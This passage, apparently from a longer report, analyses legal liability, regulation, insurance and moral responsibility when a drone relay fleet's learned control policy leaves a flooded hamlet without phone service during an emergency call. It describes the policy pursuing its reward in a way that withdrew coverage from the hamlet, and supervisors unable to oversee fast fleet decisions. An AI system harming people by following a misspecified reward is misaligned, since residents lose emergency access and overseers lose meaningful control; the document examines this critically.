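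A relay that loses its backhaul but keeps transmitting might do more harm than no relay at all, because a phone may stay connected to it instead of placing the emergency call through a rival company's working mast. The caller could then argue that the operator had taken away a connection he would otherwise have had. This is a much stronger claim than that a drone should have been there. The operator could easily prevent the problem by making the base station stop transmitting when its backhaul fails.

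An ambulance service can be liable once it accepts a call, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), where an ambulance came late without good reason. But the husband's call never reached an ambulance service. If he had a contract with the phone company, its terms probably did not promise coverage everywhere. A British company can't use its terms to exclude liability for a death caused by its negligence, but this rule helps him only if the company owed him a duty of care and breached it.

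The husband might also have a claim under European product law. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm's is, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. He could argue that this rule covers placement software sold for emergency calls. The developer would answer that phone networks have many purposes and that the policy did what its customer had asked for. Leaving a relay over the hamlet would have cut off more people in the town. A court might hesitate to call either choice defective. It could more easily find a defect if the software had misread its map and sent the relay over an empty field.

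### Proving that the call would have saved a life

Even if someone owed a duty, the husband has to prove that the failed call caused his wife's death. Suppose the call would have connected with a probability of 95%, a rescue crew would then have reached the house in time with a probability of 60%, and treatment would then have saved her with a probability of 70%. Her chance of survival if the relay had stayed was

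0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.40.

A claimant in an English civil case normally has to show that something is more likely than not, so a 40% probability is not enough. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, the House of Lords refused to compensate the patient for a reduced chance of survival. Some American states do allow compensation for a lost chance in medical cases and might award 40% of full damages. It is unclear whether their courts would extend this to phone companies.

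Under the all-or-nothing rule, repeated failures can cause several deaths without any family recovering damages. If ten people in the same position lost their signal and died, we would expect that about four of them would have survived with a working relay. None of the ten families could recover anything, because none could show that their relative was probably one of the four. The EU's presumption for complex products would not help much, because it could connect a faulty policy to the loss of signal but would not resolve the remaining doubt about the flooded roads and the woman's heart.

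### American immunities and the duty to share networks

US law also protects many of the possible defendants. Federal law gives mobile companies at least as much protection from claims over emergency calls as each state gives its local landline companies. State rules differ, but many allow claims only for serious misconduct. In North Carolina, for example, phone companies are immune from damages over the operation of the 911 system unless their misconduct was wanton or wilful. Using a policy that neglected the hamlet would probably not meet that standard unless the company knew about the neglect and ignored it. A separate drone company might not have the same protection.

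People generally can't sue the federal government over decisions that involve policy judgement, such as whether to serve a town or a hamlet. The main disaster relief law repeats this protection. Many states also follow the rule that public services owe their duties to the public as a whole rather than to individuals. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), women who had called the police during a break-in could not recover damages, although the officers had left without discovering the attackers inside. An agency may still owe someone a duty if it made them a specific promise and they relied on it.

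The case for these immunities is reasonable. Emergency services must decide quickly with too few vehicles and crews, and a phone company that feared a lawsuit for every failed call might send no drones at all. But they cover poor preparation as well as hard choices during a disaster, and remove one reason for companies to test their equipment.

American carriers have some duties to one another's customers. Under rules that the FCC adopted in 2022, mobile carriers must have arrangements that let customers of a failed network use a working one in a disaster. They must also test these arrangements and help one another with repairs. A carrier can refuse roaming if it is technically impractical or would harm service to its own customers. Another rule requires carriers to pass on a 911 call from any compatible phone, even if the caller is not their customer. An AT&T relay over the hamlet would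 therefore have to carry the husband's call even if he used another carrier. Neither rule requires AT&T to send a relay to the hamlet or leave it there.

### How Australia's regulator acted over failed calls

A regulator can penalise a phone company without proving that a failed call caused a death. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian company Optus blocked some calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number. iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* links the outage to four deaths. The Australian Communications and Media Authority opened an investigation, noting that phone companies must ensure that emergency calls get through "at all times" (ACMA).

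In July 2026 the regulator took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges that on 1,005 occasions the company failed to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the right place. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each contravention. If the court treats each occasion as one contravention, the upper limit is

1,005 × A$250,000 ≈ A$251 million.

The actual penalty could be far lower. Optus companies paid just over A$12 million for breaches related to emergency calls after an earlier outage, in November 2023. The case over the 2025 outage does not appear to have reached a judgment.

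The regulator has to show that the company did not meet its obligations for these calls, but not that an ambulance would have arrived in time. That makes its case much easier to prove than the husband's. Any penalty goes to the Australian government, so bereaved families would need to bring their own claims or reach a settlement to get compensation.

In Britain, Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after a fault the previous year stopped nearly 14,000 emergency calls from connecting, although Ofcom had no confirmed reports of serious harm. The fine was about £1,250 per failed call, far too little to compensate for a death but enough to make careful testing worthwhile for a company that handles millions of calls.

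This approach would be harder to apply to a relay fleet. Faults in Optus's and BT's own systems stopped calls on networks that were supposed to be working. In the hamlet, the flood destroyed the network, and the phone company could argue that without the drones residents would have had no service at all. A call attempted without any signal also leaves no record at the base station. A regulator could more easily enforce a limited duty that begins once a company announces service in a village. The company would have to test the backhaul, warn residents before withdrawing service and report every interruption.

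### Who should pay?

Making the operator strictly liable for crashes would be a modest change to British law, where the owner or long-term hirer already pays. The operator chooses the crew, maintains the aircraft and decides whether it is too windy to fly, so it can do more than a hire firm to prevent an accident. An injured passer-by would need to sue only the operator, which could then recover money from a developer or manufacturer that was at fault.

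Strict liability for failed calls would be a mistake because it would keep some operators from sending drones. An operator that connected 760 of the valley's 960 phones could face claims from the other 200 users, while a company that sent no drones would face none. Liability for breaking a specific promise, or for transmitting without a working backhaul, would avoid most of this problem.

Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to pay for a crash. EU law requires most aircraft to be insured against harm to people on the ground, but exempts model aircraft under 20 kilograms. The minimum cover for aircraft under 500 kilograms is about one million dollars per accident. The Law Commission wants the UK government's review of drone insurance to consider flights in which one pilot controls several drones, the overall risk of each operation, and access to accident data.

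When several drones fly together, their accidents may not be independent. Suppose each of five relays has a 1% chance of causing a million-dollar accident during a mission. The expected cost is $50,000 whether or not they fail independently. If they do, the chance that all five cause accidents is one in ten billion. If accidents happen only when a fault in their shared control policy makes all five fail together, that chance is 1%, and the insurer has to be ready to pay $5 million. An insurer with records only for single drones could set a reasonable average price and still be unable to pay the claims from such a failure.

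However, liability insurance pays only when someone is legally liable, so requiring the operator to buy more would not help the husband if nobody owed him a duty.

Companies can also divide the cost through indemnities, which are promises to reimburse one another. An integrator might ask the policy developer to cover any claim over the software, but the promise is worth little if the developer is small and uninsured. The EU Directive allows an integrator to agree instead not to recover its losses from a small software firm. This could help new developers enter the market, and it gives integrators a strong reason to test the policy themselves. Companies cannot use such contracts to reduce an injured person's rights.

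A contract may be more useful for protecting phone service. The council could withhold part of the operator's fee whenever a village loses coverage for more than five minutes without warning. It would not have to prove that anyone had died, and both sides would know the penalty before the flight. The operator would also have a reason to ask for a policy that gives weight to the hamlet's coverage. In England the contract could give residents a right to enforce it, though operators would probably charge much more for that.

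A compensation fund could pay people who have no successful claim. The Directive lets EU countries use such funds for victims of defective products when no company can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money. The husband would qualify only if the policy or another product was defective. A country could create a broader fund for failed emergency calls, financed by a levy on phone companies. That fund would still need a rule for cases in which an ambulance might not have saved the patient.

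The fund could pay in proportion to the chance of survival that each person lost. In the example of the ten families, each would receive 40% of full compensation, which costs the same as paying four of them in full. Estimating that chance for every death would be slow and often painful for the relatives. A fixed payment would be simpler, but it would give some families too much and others too little. Phone companies would have little reason to improve their service if they all paid the same levy, so those with more failed calls should pay more. The fund would need a reliable count of those failures, including calls attempted from places the relay had already left.

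## Moral responsibility, blame and responders' trust

A compensation fund could pay the husband in the hamlet even if nobody had done anything wrong, but he might still want someone to answer for the relay's departure. According to a well-known philosophical argument, there may be nobody he can fairly hold responsible when a machine has learned its own behaviour.

### The responsibility gap

The argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and it goes roughly like this:

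1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
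4. Such machines often act too fast, or on too much information, for a person to supervise them.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible. Society can't simply give these machines up either, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift system that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the program was sound and that the lift has since changed its own settings. The lift also makes mistakes by design, because it learns by trial and error while people are using it.

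The third step fits most relay policies poorly because they stop learning before the drones fly, so a developer can test the exact network the drones will carry. Matthias also argues that a neural network is a black box even after training, because its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. That argument still applies to a fixed policy, which can surprise its developer.

But people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. Matthias considers this in a footnote and rejects it, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a given lift will. This sets the standard too high. Suppose an operator knows that its policy leaves a village without service on one mission in 200. It can't say which mission that will be, but over 200 missions the chance of at least one such failure is

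1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the operator flies anyway, it has accepted that risk on the villagers' behalf, and they can reasonably ask why.

Matthias partly concedes the point in two other footnotes, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning and that a society might knowingly accept a risky technology for its benefits. He treats the sale as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. Operators of relay drones usually do have a safer system available, so picking a learned policy is a real choice. Crews in Guangxi drew their own routes, and in simulations with up to five drones, a conventional planner scored about as well as learned policies.

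The hamlet case is an especially poor example of a responsibility gap. The policy did what its reward encouraged, and anyone who had worked through a small example with a town and a hamlet could have predicted that. People also chose to leave headwinds out of the simulator.

A responsibility gap can remain even when everyone has been careful. The developer might have trained the policy with headwinds and had an independent team look for hard cases, and the policy might still fail because a repaired mast came back on air just as a message between two drones was lost. It would be unfair to blame anyone for that. Learning probably makes such cases more common, but they also happen without it. In Matthias's example, a technician steering a Mars vehicle loses it in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

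A more practical problem is that the relevant knowledge may be split between people. The developer knew the reward and the council knew about the hamlet, but neither knew both, so neither could have foreseen the result alone. One question from the council would have been enough to reveal the problem, so it would be odd to excuse both because neither asked.

Matthias also distinguishes two meanings of responsibility: being able to explain what one intended and believed, and deserving a reaction such as resentment or gratitude. The operator could owe the husband an explanation even if it doesn't deserve his resentment. It would have to tell him why the drone left, who chose the reward and what has changed since, which it can do only if it kept the records.

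### Blaming the nearest person

People usually blame someone for an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun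 replacing them on other aircraft.

When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, suspicion fell on the safety driver within days. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off in self-driving mode.

Elish argues that the operators' mistakes hid those of designers and managers. The operators did make mistakes. The Air France pilots had enough information and time to recover, and the Uber driver was looking down. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish includes a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had been working for months before the public heard about it. A moral crumple zone is more likely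 after a sudden, public accident in which the operator seemed to be in control.

That describes someone supervising a relay fleet rather well. Five drones that each choose an action ten times a second make 180,000 choices an hour. The supervisor sees five dots on a map and has a button that stops all the drones. If one drone drifts away from the hamlet and somebody dies, anyone who replays the screen can point to the moment the supervisor should have pressed the button. But pressing it would also have frozen the other four drones, perhaps where they served nobody. The Docklands pilot, whose screen showed the wind speed in a corner nobody had pointed out, would have been just as easy to blame.

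Some proposals for human oversight could make this worse. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca says a swarm's operator can take responsibility for decisions in high-risk tasks. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), two pilots' organisations want humans to keep "full control and accountability". That is fair as long as the people held accountable also have control. To control a relay fleet, the supervisor would need an alarm when a village loses service, a way to hold one drone without stopping the rest, and enough time to act. EASA now suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

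### How many drones can one person supervise?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, explains that they estimate it from two times: how long a robot works usefully after an instruction and how long the instruction takes. In the simplest version, one is divided by the other. If a relay needs attention every ten minutes and each decision takes two, one person can manage

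10 ÷ 2 = 5 relays.

One supervisor can manage five relays only if they need attention at different times. If a gust affects all five at once, the last one waits eight minutes for help. Learned coordination could let drones work longer unattended, so that one person could supervise more of them, but a supervisor given more drones on the basis of calm weather could be overwhelmed in a storm.

*GURU* summarises field studies by Adams and colleagues (2023) for the US defence research agency DARPA. One person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, so few people would want to rely on this arrangement for emergency calls.

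The number of drones also changes during a mission as some break down and others return from charging. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 members of the public online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people watched 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between clips. In the other, 18 people watched 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

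Small changes in number made little difference to accuracy, but when the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Compared with clips where the number stayed the same, workload ratings tended to stay high after a small drop and to be equal or lower after a small rise. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as earlier effort carrying over after a drop and people adjusting gradually to a rise. People may also have anchored on the rating they had just given, which would produce both results.

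For a relay crew, this is a modest reason to bring drones back into service one or two at a time. The researchers also suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of the residue, which seems a poor idea because large increases made people less accurate. They acknowledge that the task is remote from relay work, since software can easily report a missing drone. The experiment didn't test the supervisor's harder job of deciding which village should lose its relay.

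### How people divide the blame

Several recent experiments support Elish's concern. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. When a team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear who had caused it, participants held a person more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that person.

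How people assign responsibility also depends on who the account mentions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding the AI's developer to the account lowered participants' ratings of the human user but largely didn't change those of the AI. Participants still treated developers as a cause of the harm when the AI had acted with some independence, so ordinary people don't seem to accept that learning leaves nobody responsible. But a news report that mentions only the pilot may well lead people to blame the pilot more.

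Blame can also move to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company running the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

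In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. When they are left out, the victim or user gained extra blame in 27%, which is the better measure. None of the cases involved drones, but people could easily ask why the couple in the hamlet hadn't left when the flood came.

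*Who is responsible* (2025), a review of blame for robot errors, cites earlier research in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how predictable it had been. It also notes that people tend to credit a large group for good results and blame a smaller one for bad results.

Two surveys of professionals got very different answers about the person working beside the machine. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be mainly responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports an EASA survey of 231 aviation professionals that closed in January 2024. In one scenario, a digital air traffic controller failed and let aircraft get too close to each other while a human colleague coordinated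 traffic in and out of the area. The survey asked separately who should be "responsible" and who should be "accountable".

| Party chosen | Himeji, emergency drive | EASA, responsible | EASA, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working with the system | 56% | 13% | 6% |
| That person's organisation | 18% | 34% | 39% |
| Designer or manufacturer | 26% | 38% | 28% |
| Approval or oversight authority | – | 16% | 27% |

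The Himeji firefighters who chose the crew were blaming people like themselves, even though the survey had told them that nobody on board would need to touch the wheel or pedals. An even larger share of the firefighters (62%) chose the crew for an ordinary drive. Those who chose the crew for both kinds of drive gave it an average of about 85% of the responsibility. One respondent wrote that they wouldn't use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

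The difference between the surveys may have more to do with the questions than with the respondents' professions. In EASA's scenario, the digital controller had failed and the human had a separate job. The Himeji questionnaire didn't include what caused the crash or whether the crew could have prevented it, so respondents may have imagined a crew that should have intervened. For a relay fleet, this suggests writing down beforehand exactly what the supervisor is expected to notice and do. Of EASA's respondents, 98% wanted regulation of accountability for highly automated systems, and one feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

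### What responders would hand over

The most relevant study of responders is an older one, *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020), which used three focus groups with 23 fire service staff in Britain and Spain. The researchers explained how robot swarms work, showed four scenarios and asked the same questions before and after. One scenario included robots that set up communication links inside a burning building.

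Afterwards, 20 of the 23 thought robots would be very or extremely useful. Over half ticked information tasks, including finding victims, mapping and communication links, while far fewer ticked putting out fires or rescuing people. They also said radio reception was poor in many places they went to, and that relays would help. Fifteen preferred semi-autonomous robots. They wanted people to keep making the decisions because a robot could, for example, feed the fire by opening a window.

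Their requirements would be useful to anyone designing a relay fleet. Robots should be quick to set up, provide short, relevant information instead of raw data, and store time-stamped records for later investigations. A supervisor's screen might therefore show "Hamlet: no calls for six minutes" and display the signal readings only on request.

Other answers are harder to interpret. The number of firefighters who preferred many robots to one or a few rose from three to ten during the sessions, but the researchers spent part of the sessions explaining the advantages of swarms. The swarms they described followed simple rules, so the firefighters weren't judging trained policies. The firefighters probably also thought of a communication link as a helpful tool and didn't consider that it might choose which of two villages to serve.

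EASA's respondents made a similar distinction between tasks. On a 1-to-7 scale combining comfort, trust and acceptance, they gave their highest average score, 4.9, to software that assigns airlines to airport terminals, which has little to do with safety. They gave their lowest, 3.6, to an AI that replaced air traffic controllers, because they expected to lose the skills they would need if it failed. Relay crews could have the same problem if they stopped practising with hand-planned routes. Of the 231 respondents, 171 rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. The survey was open only to aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it, and their answers are almost three years old.

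Trust also depends on the situation. The Himeji firefighters trusted the self-driving ambulance less, and felt more anxious about it, on an emergency run than on an ordinary drive. Only one of the 34 had ever used a highly automated driving service, so they were judging something they had to imagine. Similarly, a responder who trusts a relay fleet in a drill may trust it less during a flood.

None of these answers shows whether a system deserves trust. A crew that has seen a fleet work on 20 call-outs will probably trust it, yet its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Trust can also be too low. One firefighter warned that "the first time it fails that's it", but a single failure might be a poor reason to abandon a fleet that connects more people than the alternatives do. Researchers could use drills to measure how closely a crew's trust matches the fleet's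 reliability. Before each flight, the crew would say which villages they expected to stay connected, and test calls would show how often they were right.
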